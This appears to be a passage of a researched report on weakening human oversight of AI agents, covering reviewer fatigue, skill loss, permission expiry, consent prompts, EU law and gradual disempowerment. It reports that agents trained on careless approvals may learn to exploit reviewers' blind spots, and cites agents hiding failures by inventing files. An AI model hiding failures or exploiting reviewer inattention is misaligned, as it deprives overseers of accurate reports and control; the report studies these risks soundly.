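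Companies often use people's ratings to train AI models, so a careless reviewer can affect more than their own work. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that steadily weakens oversight. An agent produces more than its user can read, and the tired user starts to approve anything that sounds plausible. The company counts each approval as a sign that the agent did well, so training favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are easier to approve without thinking. Although nobody intended it, the next version of the agent is harder to oversee.

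The two imaginary reviewers from the discussion of measurement illustrate how much carelessness could weaken the training signal. Reviewer A approves 98% of safe requests and 10% of dangerous ones, so an agent trained on A's answers gets approval 88 percentage points less often when it chooses a dangerous action. Reviewer B approves about 97% of safe requests and 86% of dangerous ones, so the difference is only 11 points. If a reassuring explanation raised B's approval of dangerous requests by 12 points, the agent would get approval slightly more often by choosing the dangerous action and explaining it well than by choosing the safe one.

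An agent could also learn which mistakes its reviewers tend to overlook. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures, for example by inventing files they could not find.

Part of this loop has some experimental support. Companies train "preference models" to predict which answers people will like, then use them to train chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* used test prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over the user's judgement. A preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes favoured answers that took over in this way. But Mitchell and colleagues present the full loop as a possibility and don't trace it through any product. A company could weaken the loop by checking approvals against an independent measure of quality before using them, as they recommend.

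The summary "oversight degrades the overseer" goes further than the evidence offered for it. Much of that evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who check its work. A developer who reads an agent's code closely is still practising a skill that oversight requires. People whose oversight has shrunk to clicking "yes" are at greater risk, because they practise neither writing code nor reading it.

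### Whether people will adapt

Mitchell and colleagues consider an objection that these effects are modest and will fade. People learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, and they may do the same with agents.

They reply that a search engine's user only has to judge the results, while an agent's user has to authorise actions and keep track of a plan already under way. They add that people report difficulty staying attentive, and that one study found weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with AI. Finally, they argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

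The brain study and the reports describe what happens now, so they can't show whether people will adapt later. Still, the comparison with search engines seems weak, partly because people test a search engine every time they use it, while an agent's serious mistakes are rare and may go unnoticed for months.

Software engineers who use agents every day disagree about the risk. In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried about what the company calls a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose them by using it. One engineer said they were definitely losing skills but could get them back if needed. Another doubted that programming would return to the way it was. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work,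 so most were still checking much of it.

But they were getting fewer opportunities to practise. Between February and August 2025, the average number of times a person gave input in a Claude Code session at Anthropic fell from 6.2 to 4.1. These employees work for the company that makes Claude, and their survey answers were not anonymous, so some may have played down their concerns.

Experienced people who let a skill lapse may be able to recover it, but newcomers may never acquire it. One senior engineer at Anthropic said they could judge Claude's answers because they had learned to program "the hard way". Research on colonoscopy training offers some reassurance. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, reports that training with AI improved the quality of the trainees' later examinations.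 This result may not extend to coding agents, because an AI that marks a growth on a screen shows the trainee what to look for, while an agent that fixes a bug out of the user's sight teaches them very little.

### Working without the AI

A remedy can restore performance to its earlier level or only slow its decline. Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies, including two of their own, and invite others to test them.

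The most direct way to preserve a skill is to keep using it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if that was impossible. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule work or simulations with the AI off, and to record doctors' performance separately with and without it.

Doctors at the Polish clinics already worked without AI on many days, but detection still fell. If the AI was responsible, regular unaided work did not prevent the effect, at least when it alternated with AI-assisted work. The Norwegian doctors, who stopped using AI altogether, performed about as well as before. This is the nearest thing to field evidence of recovery, but it is indirect, because nobody measured their unaided performance during the AI phase, and it may never have declined.

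Pilots are the usual precedent for manual practice. The Polish team cites research in which heavy use of automation weakened pilots' manual skills. This supports practising, but it doesn't show how much practice restores the skills. Nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends that operators learn general problem-solving strategies rather than responses to particular failures.

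Some people do this kind of practice willingly. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally solve a problem by hand to keep their skills, even when they know Claude could do it.

### Making reviewers think before they approve

Another remedy is for reviewers to record their own answer before they see the AI's. This should keep them from just adopting the AI's view, and it leaves a record of how often reviewers and the AI disagree. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. In their reply to the letters, the Polish doctors say that such techniques might help restore critical thinking, but that few studies have tested them on outcomes that matter to patients.

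Forming an independent answer also takes effort. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. A developer can't reasonably write every command before seeing the agent's version, but they could note which files a task should affect before reading the agent's plan, and would then notice if the plan included others.

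Some simpler ways to make reviewers pay attention don't work well. Industrial plants have long made operators log instrument readings, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A prompt that makes users type "yes" instead of clicking a button could fail in the same way. Teaching people about AI's weaknesses is not enough either. Sánchez reports a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice.

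### Planted errors and breaks

Planted errors can measure reviewers' attention, and might also help maintain it by giving them something to find. Airports show screeners fictitious weapons, which suggests that the method is practical on a large scale but doesn't prove that it keeps screeners alert.

Software companies would have to plant errors carefully. Bainbridge warns against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because operators would stop trusting it. A planted bug makes a coding agent look less reliable than it is, whereas a fictitious weapon in a suitcase doesn't make the X-ray machine look worse. Telling reviewers about each planted error as soon as they respond would limit this damage and give them feedback they rarely get from real mistakes.

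Breaks and rotation are meant to keep reviewers attentive. If people can watch a quiet display effectively for only about half an hour, short turns should help. But a reviewer taking over needs time to understand what the system has been doing, and the operators Bainbridge described allowed 15 to 30 minutes for this. Someone reviewing an agent could spend much of a short turn catching up. Rotation therefore suits work that comes in separate pieces, such as X-ray images, better than a long task in which each step depends on the ones before it.

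| Remedy | What it could restore | Evidence from real work | Do users dislike it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular work without AI | Skill | Indirect and mixed, from colonoscopy | Some choose it |
| Recording one's own answer first | Attention to that decision | Little on outcomes for patients | Probably, on early evidence |
| Planted errors | Attention | Airports use them, which doesn't prove they work | Unclear |
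| Breaks and rotation | Attention | Inferred from studies of people watching displays | Unclear |
| Training in AI's weaknesses | Neither, if used alone | Trained doctors still followed wrong advice in a trial | Unclear |

These remedies all take time, which is what people hope to save by using an agent. A developer who does one task in ten by hand, for example, gives up only about a tenth of the time the agent would have saved. But an employer that sets targets that assume the agent does everything leaves no time even for that. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that employers drop targets that discourage careful checking and avoid choosing reviewers who benefit when the agent's work is approved.

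## Prompts, expiry dates and opt-in rules that returned control

Even after reviewers recover their attention, the permissions they granted months ago remain in force. Phone and browser makers have tried for years to help people take such permissions back, and European law requires some companies to ask first. To show that these steps restored control, a study has to measure users' control after they lost it and again after the change, and the gain has to last. Most of the evidence fails at least one of these tests, and the best of it comes from phones rather than AI.

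### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple gives every iPhone an advertising identifier, a random number that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. For years, apps could read it unless the owner found a setting that stopped them. In April 2021 Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency, which makes each app ask before it tracks someone across other companies' apps. Users can allow this or choose "Ask App Not to Track", and Apple withholds the identifier from any app they haven't allowed.

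*Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023) measured the effect with records from an ad-buying platform. In the United States, the share of ad slots on Apple devices that belonged to trackable users fell from 73% in the weeks before the change to 18% between October 2021 and March 2022. On Android, which kept its old rules, the share stayed at about 94%. Across 19 countries, the share on Apple devices fell by an average of 46 percentage points, with the smallest fall, 24 points, in Indonesia.

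They also broke down the American figures for one day before the change and one day almost a year later. On the first day, 93% of users were adults, and 79% of those adults had left tracking on, so apps could track 0.93 × 0.79, or about 74%, of all users. On the later day, 54% of adults still let apps ask them, apps did ask 93% of these, and 36% of the people they asked agreed:

0.93 × 0.54 × 0.93 × 0.36 = 0.17

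Weighted by how many ads people see, about 46% of adults blocked all such requests, 32% refused individual ones, 18% agreed, and apps never asked the remaining 4%. The new default did little by itself, because it decided the matter only for that 4%. Most of the fall came from people who chose to refuse. They could have refused earlier, but the old default had kept many of them in an arrangement they turned out not to want.

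The gain seems to have lasted, although the later figures come from companies that sell advertising measurement. IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall* cites data from one of them, Adjust, showing that the share of users who agreed to tracking rose from 16% in May 2021 to 25% a year later. MediaPost later reported 29%, and AppsFlyer (2025) describes a steady climb over four years. None of these is directly comparable with the 18% above. AdExchanger explains that some published rates count everyone's current setting, so they are a poor measure of how people answer the prompt. But all of them are far below the share of users apps could track before.

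The opt-in rate can rise even if apps aren't wearing people down. If those who most dislike tracking block every request, apps can ask only the more willing users, who agree more often. Kraft and colleagues found signs of this, as a larger share of the remaining users agreed where more people blocked all requests. But an app can also choose when to ask, for instance just after a player reaches a new level in a game. In *Ask App Not to Track*, DeGiulio, Lee and Birrell classified the 200 most popular free iPhone apps by how they framed the request and what pages they placed around it. Developers have had years to learn which versions work.

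Some apps also worked around a user's refusal to be tracked. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared old and new versions of 1,759 apps from the British App Store by inspecting their code and recording their internet traffic for 30 seconds after launch. The new versions ran on a phone set to refuse all tracking, and Apple withheld its identifier from them. But the average number of tracking libraries, which are ready-made code that collects data, fell only from 3.7 to 3.6 per app, and the average number of tracking servers each app contacted rose from 4.0 to 4.7. Several apps shared a substitute identifier computed from details of the phone, a practice called fingerprinting that Apple forbids.

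A phone can contact a tracking server without the server recognising it, so these counts don't measure how much tracking survived. The financial motive for evasion is fairly clear. Kraft and colleagues estimate that American ad slots sold for 51% more when the user was trackable, and that the prompt cost publishers about 21% of their advertising revenue from Apple users.

Kollnig and colleagues found that Apple did some tracking itself, and that its rules exempted tracking within a single company's apps. *Apple is forced to stop favoring its own apps in personal data* (Chen, 2026) reports that Germany's competition authority objected that the prompts favoured Apple's own apps. The authority closed its investigation in August 2026 after Apple promised to revise the prompts. *En Europe, Apple va revoir son anti tracker pour iOS* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Apple will have to follow the same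 rules as other developers in nearly all of the European Union (EU). Those developers also get more flexibility in how they ask for consent, according to *Apple Agrees to Rework App Tracking Transparency Prompts in Germany* (iClarified, 2026). It is too early to measure the effect on users. Stricter treatment of Apple might help them, but freer wording might also persuade more of them to agree to tracking.

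### Reminders after the fact

Unlike a permission request, which comes beforehand, a reminder can show users what an app has done. Since iOS 13, released in 2019, iPhones have periodically reminded their owners which apps track their location in the background. According to MacRumors' *New Figures Suggest Apple's Location Privacy Controls in iOS 13 Are Working* (2020), the reminder includes a map of the places recorded and an option to limit the app's location access to when it is open. Android 10 has a similar reminder, described in the Android Open Source Project's *Background location access reminder*.

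Location Sciences, a company that verifies location data for advertisers, reported 68% less background location data from iPhones after iOS 13 came out. MarTech's *There’s been a nearly 70% decline in always-on location data* notes that the figure covers two months and the apps of a single British publisher. Apple also changed the first location request in the same release, so the drop can't be attributed to the reminders alone.

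The earlier level of consent is even less certain. iPhone in Canada's *New iOS 13 Location Privacy Features are Reportedly Working* (2020) cites one person's recollection that close to 100% of users had shared their location three years earlier, often because they didn't know they had a choice. By early 2020, fewer than half were letting apps collect it in the background. If that is roughly right, many people withdrew a permission they had never considered. Data from 2021 or later would show whether the change lasted.

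MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Report on iOS 13's Frequent Location Tracking Reminders* (2019) reports that some iPhone users complained that the reminder came back every few days even though they had repeatedly chosen "always allow". Apple replied that it had made the changes to protect privacy. The users' complaint was fair, since they had considered the matter and decided. Repeating a reminder after people have answered it also teaches them to dismiss it, much as constant approval requests from coding agents do.

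### Permissions that expire

Permissions usually stay in force when people forget about them, but Android removes some automatically. According to Google's *App hibernation*, a phone resets an app's permissions when the user hasn't opened it for a few months, as if the user had denied them in the settings. Anyone who goes back to the app has to grant them again.

The only field evidence on how much this changes is discouraging. Prange, Knierim and colleagues (2024), in *I do (not) need that Feature!*, monitored the phones of 132 Android users for two weeks in spring 2022. Half had an Android version that removes permissions automatically. Apps on those phones lost 808 permissions, but only 32 (4%) belonged to apps that the owner hadn't opened during the study, so Android can have removed very few of them itself. People with older versions changed their permissions about as often.

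Two weeks is a short time to observe an expiry that happens after months of disuse. Apps abandoned long before the study would already have lost their permissions, and the study's scanner skipped apps with no recorded use. The result is still informative about permissions on apps that people use, which this kind of expiry does not remove.

Measured reversal rates are rare, but the same study provides one. Participants began with 36,904 granted permissions and made 1,802 withdrawals within two weeks, or about 2.4% a week. That lies between the 0.5% and 5% assumed in the relax-and-restore model. The rate in everyday life is probably lower, because the researchers paid participants and asked them about their permissions every day. When participants gave reasons, the most common was that they didn't need the feature, followed by privacy.

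Automatic removal doesn't seem to have made anyone better informed. When the researchers asked whether an app had a permission that it did have, participants answered correctly 49% of the time. The figure was 44% on the newer versions and 54% on the older ones.

Google has since extended the idea to websites. Its Chrome browser withdraws a site's permission to send notifications when the site sends many and the user hardly ever responds. The browser tells the user, who can restore the permission or turn the feature off, as Google's *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* describes. In tests, notification overload fell significantly while total clicks on notifications hardly changed. This is a sensible test of an expiry rule, because clicks should have fallen too if people had wanted the notifications they lost.

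*The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications* (Buonomo, Li and Davawala, 2026) reports over seven billion fewer notifications a day on Android in 2026. But that drop also includes the effects of limits on bulk senders, detection of abusive networks and a redesigned request, so we don't know how much expiry contributed.

### Why cookie banners did less than Apple's prompt

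European law required consent for tracking before Apple did. A 2009 EU directive covers tracking on phones and computers, and the General Data Protection Regulation has applied to personal data since May 2018. Yet Kollnig and colleagues cite several studies in which a large share of the apps that tracked people did so without the required consent.

Research on cookie banners mostly compares one design with another, which doesn't show whether people have more control than they had before the banners. Kraft and colleagues summarise three experiments by Utz and colleagues on a German shopping site with 82,890 visitors. Depending on the design, between 4% and 42% of visitors responded to the banner, and between 67% and 83% of those who responded accepted. Even at the top of both ranges, only 35% of all visitors would have agreed to anything. For visitors who didn't respond, the outcome depended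 on the site's default.

In another experiment, with 40 Americans, consent averaged 55% across eight designs and 77% for designs without a button to refuse immediately. A website that wants consent can choose a design without that button.

Apple gave app makers much less freedom than websites have. It fixed the prompt's two answers and most of its layout, and it offers a single setting that lets users refuse every app at once. It also controls the identifier, so an app that never asks doesn't receive it. Websites write their own banners and decide how to treat the answer, at least until a regulator investigates. The evasion that Kollnig and colleagues found occurred where Apple relied on written rules rather than technical control.

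### Choice screens

A choice screen makes people pick a product instead of keeping the one that came with their device. In the search-engine experiment by Allcott and colleagues, this led 1.2% of Google users to switch, and they cite research that also found small effects from the EU's search-engine choice screen. Most people kept Google because they thought it was better. Apple's prompt also made people answer a question they had been able to ignore, but most refused tracking because they didn't want it.

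Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required iPhones and Android phones to offer a choice of browser. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared use of Firefox in the 27 EU countries with use in 43 others. From 15 months after the rule took effect, daily Firefox use in the EU was 113% higher on iPhones and 12% higher on Android than it would have been without the rule.

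A choice screen can double a browser's use and still get few people to switch if the browser started small. Firefox averaged about 4.8 million daily users on phones in the EU over the four years studied. The combined effect for both systems was 26%, or roughly a million extra daily users among the EU's population of about 450 million. Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* reports over six million selections of Firefox on these screens, so most selections didn't produce an additional daily user, although some people will have used Firefox already and others don't browse every day.

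Apple showed the screen to existing iPhone users, while on Android it appeared mainly during the setup of new phones, so only some Android users saw it. Akesson and colleagues estimate its effect on those users from a survey in which 36% of smartphone users planned to buy a new phone within a year. If all those new phones showed the screen, an overall effect of 12% means an effect of 12 ÷ 0.36, or about 33%, among the people who saw it. If Samsung phones, which make up about half of Android use, didn't show it, the effect was about 68%. Both figures are probably too high, because after 15 months more than a year's worth of buyers would have seen the screen.

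Apple also asked iPhone users twice to choose a default browser. The first version of the screen had a "Not Now" button. The second arrived with iOS 18.2 in December 2024 and went to people who still had Safari as their default. It removed the button, made people go through the full list, and put a newly downloaded browser in Safari's place at the bottom of the home screen. Converted to percentages, the monthly estimates put the effect on iPhones at 12% in the first month, about 59% in the tenth, when the new version came out, and 98% in the thirteenth. There was no such jump on Android at that time. This is good evidence that the second screen worked, though Apple changed too many things at once to tell which of them mattered.

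This evidence has limits. Mozilla supplied the data and employs two of the researchers. The data cover only Firefox, so they can't show which browsers people left. The comparison also assumes that, without the rule, Firefox use would have changed in the same way inside and outside the EU.

*Competition by Design*, by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, describes an experiment that could test more of these details on search engines. It has fifteen conditions on computers and iPhones. Some participants have to change their search engine and keep the new one for a week, some only have to confirm a choice, and some choose from a list that puts Google last or leaves it out. A second phase checks whether any change lasted. Kandula and colleagues note that an earlier experiment commissioned by Mozilla, reported in *Can browser choice screens be effective?* (Akesson, Luca and colleagues, 2023), took place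 in a simulated environment, so theirs changes the settings on people's own devices. They were still collecting data when they described the experiment, so it doesn't yet show whether any of the screens work.

A choice screen might do more if users saw it after trying an alternative. Allcott and colleagues simulated a rule that makes Bing the default in every browser and later shows a choice screen. Google's share fell by 15 percentage points, compared with about one point for a screen shown when someone first installs Google's Chrome browser, and users were no worse off on average. The trial corrects wrong beliefs about Bing, and the later screen prompts people who dislike it to switch back when they would otherwise have forgotten. This is only a simulation, and regulators may reasonably hesitate to give millions of people a search engine they didn't ask for.

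### What carries over to AI permissions

Repeated requests annoy both iPhone users and users of coding agents, but the two groups respond in opposite ways. After Apple introduced its prompt, the share of American adults who blocked all tracking requests rose from 21% to 46%. Kraft and colleagues suggest that some were tired of answering. Tired users of coding agents tend to approve everything. One difference is that the easiest way to stop Apple's requests is a single switch that refuses every app, while the easiest way to stop an agent's is "don't ask again", which grants permission. Another is that refusing tracking has almost no downside for the user, while refusing an agent stops the work.

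So a vendor can't copy Apple's switch exactly. It could offer an easy and safe way to avoid prompts, such as letting the agent work without them inside a limited workspace, as OpenAI already does. Making this the default would help inattentive users, since prompts only help people who read them.

Asking a second time seems to have worked for browsers, and the location reminders may have worked because they came with a map. An agent could likewise list once a month what it did under each standing permission, including what the user never saw. Prange and colleagues found that people tend to revise permissions in batches. Of the scans that detected any change, 78% detected several. A single review of the whole list would fit that habit better than separate questions and show people the combined effect of permissions they had granted one by one.

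Expiry needs more care with agents than with phone apps. Android removes permissions from apps that nobody uses, but a developer's broad `python` rule is risky because the agent uses it all the time. According to Google's documentation, an app can also count as used without any action by its owner, for instance when another app calls on it. Under such a rule, an agent would keep its own permissions from expiring by working. For agents, the expiry period would have to start when the user last confirmed the permission.

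A fixed term for saved rules would add little work. A developer with 60 rules that each last 20 weeks would renew about three a week. But renewals restore control only if people read the prompts, and someone who approves 97% of requests may well renew 97% of rules. With shorter terms for the few broad rules and longer ones for the rest, users would get more frequent prompts about the rules that permit the most.

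A change in what the agent can do is an even better reason to ask the user again. Someone who let last year's model run commands may be more or less willing to give the same permission to a model that can work alone for hours. Yet a rule saved in a settings file stays the same when the vendor installs a new model. Claude Code partly addresses this by suspending the broadest rules in auto mode, but a change of model doesn't trigger the suspension. No published study has measured how expiry, renewal after an upgrade, or a yearly opt-in affects the control people have over an AI agent.

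A trial before the choice would also have to work differently, since a developer may see no serious accident in two weeks of auto mode. At the end of the trial, vendors could make up for some of this missing experience by showing developers which commands the automatic reviewer blocked, along with a few harmless commands that were planted as a test and that it missed.

The phone cases suggest that duties on vendors work better than duties on users. Apple's prompt required little effort from users, and it worked best where Apple could enforce their answer against other companies. With many AI agents, the company that asks for permission also builds the agent and profits when people use it more. Apple's exemptions for its own tracking suggest that such a company may favour itself, and regulators took five years to get them revised. The maker of the operating system could control the permissions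 instead, since it can stop an agent from opening a file even if the agent's own settings allow it. That would help less where the same company makes both the operating system and the agent, as Apple, Google and Microsoft do.

### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric features, two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the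 necessary training and authority.

These rules are meant to ensure effective control, but they don't cover most of the products discussed so far. The "high-risk" category includes uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and border control, but would usually exclude a coding agent or a personal assistant. Article 14 also doesn't require permissions to expire.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for those systems, and until August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices. It is too soon to know whether Article 14 leads overseers to catch more errors.

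| Intervention | Who has to act | Measured change | Period measured | Evidence that it returned control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's tracking prompt | Apps ask, users answer, Apple enforces | Trackable share of US ad slots fell from 73% to 18% | Almost a year, with weaker data for four | Strong for the identifier, weak for tracking as a whole |
| iPhone location reminders | The phone reminds, users decide | 68% less background data at one publisher | Two months | Suggestive |
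| Expiry of unused Android permissions | The phone | At most about 4% of withdrawals | Two weeks | Weak, and the effect may be small |
| Expiry of Chrome notification permissions | The browser | Fewer notifications, hardly fewer clicks | Google's own tests | Suggestive, mainly for reducing nuisance |
| Cookie banners | Sites ask, users answer each one | Consent depends heavily on design | Single visits | Weak, with no comparison before and after |
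| Browser choice screens | The phone asks, users choose | Firefox use up 113% on iPhones and 12% on Android | More than 15 months | Good for changing what some people use, but few people moved |
| A choice after a trial period | The vendor sets the trial and then asks | Google's share down 15 points in a simulation | None | Untested |
| AI permissions that expire or need renewal | The vendor, then users | None | None | Untested |
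| Article 14 of the AI Act | Developers of high-risk systems | None | None | Untested |

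## How individual steps could add up across organisations and societies

Reminders and expiry dates return control to one user at a time. But a person can set everything the way they want and still dislike the result, because it also depends on what everybody else chooses. People who fear that societies could gradually lose control of AI mostly worry about this combined effect.

### The railway that closed

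In the 1950s a passenger railway served the small city of Ithaca, New York. The trains were slow and uncomfortable but ran in all weathers, so people drove, flew or took the bus when they could and relied on the train when they couldn't. The railway earned too little to continue and, to the travellers' dismay, closed the line in May 1959, according to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016).

In his 1966 essay "The Tyranny of Small Decisions", the economist Alfred Kahn discussed a railway line that closed after travellers chose to drive. Each decision to drive was sensible and too small to affect the railway by itself, and each driver assumed that the train would still be there next time. Together, those decisions helped close the line. Kahn argued that people's small purchases can add up to a result they would have voted against if anyone had asked.

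For example, suppose 10,000 residents each take three train trips a year at $5 a trip, so the railway earns $150,000. Running the line costs $250,000, so the company closes it. If each resident would have paid $30 a year to have the train available, the line was worth $300,000 to them, more than it cost to run, but they lost it because the railway charged only for trips.

As a similar test, Kahn proposed asking travellers how much they would have pledged each year in prepaid tickets, but he didn't survey anyone. His evidence that people would have pledged more than they spent was that he would have done so himself, so we don't know whether Ithaca's line was worth its cost.

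Quinn's man with the electric current makes all the choices himself, whereas Kahn's railway depended on the choices of many travellers. They could have thought carefully about every trip and still lost the railway. Someone who foresaw the closure and took the train every day would have had many slow journeys and lost it anyway. More careful individual choices don't solve this kind of problem, because the travellers need a way to decide together.

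### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. The argument has four main steps.

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people partly because voters and shoppers deliberately influence them, but perhaps more because institutions need people. Companies need workers, who then spend their wages. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictatorship needs human police, who can refuse orders.

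Next, AI replaces what people contribute. Looms and calculators each took over one narrow task, but AI could eventually do nearly all the thinking that people are paid for. A government that can tax AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. If it also has automated police and soldiers, it no longer needs much consent from citizens.

Those who hold back then fall behind their competitors. A company that insists on human checks is slower than a rival that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure in trade and war. People also have less reason to train for work they expect AI to take over.

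Finally, people become less able to correct these changes just as they need to. Suppose AI takes over most jobs and the government supports everyone by taxing AI companies. This prevents poverty, but citizens now rely on the government for their income, while the government no longer needs their taxes. Protests may also achieve less if the state uses AI to predict and prevent them.

The possible outcomes range from a milder one, in which people live comfortably but decide very little, to the worst, in which they can't secure food or land because AI systems outbid them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence with no realistic way to restore it. Depending on AI does not by itself meet this definition, since people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules.

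### Evidence and conjecture

| Step | Evidence | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | States that live on oil money tend to depend less on their citizens | How much good treatment would survive without the need |
| AI replaces people's labour, taxes and consent | AI already does some of the work | That it will replace nearly all of it, including soldiers and officials |
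| Competition punishes those who hold back | Some employers already penalise staff who don't use AI | That careful companies and countries would have to give in |
| The means of correction weaken | Industries such as tobacco have used their money to influence policy and public opinion | That every means would fail, and permanently |

The oil states are the best evidence for the first step, but they differ from other countries in many ways besides their income. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions may outlast a government's need for taxes. But Norway still needs people to run its schools, courts and army. Every country so far has depended on its people's work, so there is no direct historical test of the whole argument.

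Some direct evidence of competitive pressure comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which mentions that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. But pressure to use AI is different from pressure to stop checking its work. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that people will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone, so for a while the winners may be people who supervise AI well.

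### Whether people would notice and react

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include many processes that make things worse and almost none that slow them down. People have often resisted new machines. English textile workers destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters demanded rules on AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. He also expects the United States, Europe and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a worldwide loss of influence less likely.

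Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that people may notice the process and still fail to stop it, because companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politics and public opinion. The machine-breakers noticed what was happening, but Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. His examples are better evidence that people will react than that they will succeed. He also thinks AI could lead to serious conflict between people who depend on it for their living and those it displaces.

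People are also less likely to resist a change while it seems to benefit them. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. If that happened, workers would have little reason to protest until they had lost much of their bargaining power.

Differences in how much countries limit AI might not last, because a country that limits it to keep its people involved could fall behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI mainly as a way to gain time, and think countries would have to coordinate to make them work.

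### Whether good advice would prevent it

Another objection is that AI systems which faithfully serve their users would warn them that they were losing control. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that aligning each system with its designer's intentions would not be enough to prevent this. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that all of humanity could lose power even if researchers solved this technical problem, but guesses that this is a tenth as likely as a small group seizing extreme power or AI with the wrong goals causing a catastrophe. Even if that guess is right, the risk is not negligible. If those other disasters had a 20% chance of happening, this one would have a 2% chance.

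The example of Ithaca's travellers shows why honest advice might not be enough. An excellent adviser would recommend driving to anyone who asked how to reach New York City on a sunny morning. It could correctly give every traveller the same advice on every fine day until the railway line closed. It could also warn them about the closure, but no traveller could prevent it alone.

AI advisers could be more useful if they helped people act together. They might ask all 10,000 residents what the railway was worth to them and arrange a joint pledge, which would have taken a lot of work in 1959. But people would have to want such help and act on it, and governments sometimes ignore the good economists they already have.

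*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since well-aligned AI could be less selfish and more competent than people. That may be true of many decisions. But if people could never reverse the handover, they would depend on their original judgement of the AI having been right.

### Drift for users, decisions by vendors

A third objection is that the largest losses of control would come from decisions that people can identify. Jedlička gives the example of Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute within the railway industry over how far apart to lay the rails. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty others. He expects early choices about AI, such as whether companies let anyone download their models, to have similar effects.

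Participants in online debates about *Gradual Disempowerment* have used the British monarchy to argue both sides. One argument is that the king has lost effective control over taxes but kept nominal control, since the tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. The opposing argument is that Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown, so people at the time could see much of the change happening and knew who was responsible.

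Ithaca's railway also fits this objection. The travellers made thousands of small choices, but the railway company made one large decision, on a date anyone could look up. A public authority could have offered to pay for the line or asked residents what it was worth to them.

AI products often work the same way. A user might barely have noticed when Anthropic changed a default in August 2026 or when Microsoft added Copilot to its subscriptions, but both companies made these changes deliberately.

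Unlike a user, a regulator can find out when a company changed a default, ask which alternatives the company considered, and compare what users did before and after. If it wins its case, it can change the default for everyone. Requiring vendors to report changes to defaults, along with their effects, would make this work easier.

A decision that is easy to identify can still be hard to reverse. By the time its effects are clear, other companies may have built their products around it, as railway companies did with track gauges. Competition also limits what a regulator can achieve by acting against one vendor, because users who dislike interruptions may move to a rival that asks for approval less often. A rule that applied to every vendor would avoid this problem.

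Some losses don't result from any single decision. The ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to the coastal marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts, almost half of which disappeared between 1950 and 1970. People made hundreds of separate decisions to convert small pieces of marsh to other uses, and nobody decided to destroy half the marshes. Developers who write broad `python` rules are in a similar position, although the vendor did decide that its product would accept such rules. The clearest parallel is with the thousands of employers who are separately deciding how much of AI's work their staff should check.

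### A company that ordered twice the output

He and his colleagues studied one such employer, an unnamed software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) accepted per engineer. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

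The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. estimate that developers' own use of AI multiplied their output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and the study can't determine how much of it was due to AI.

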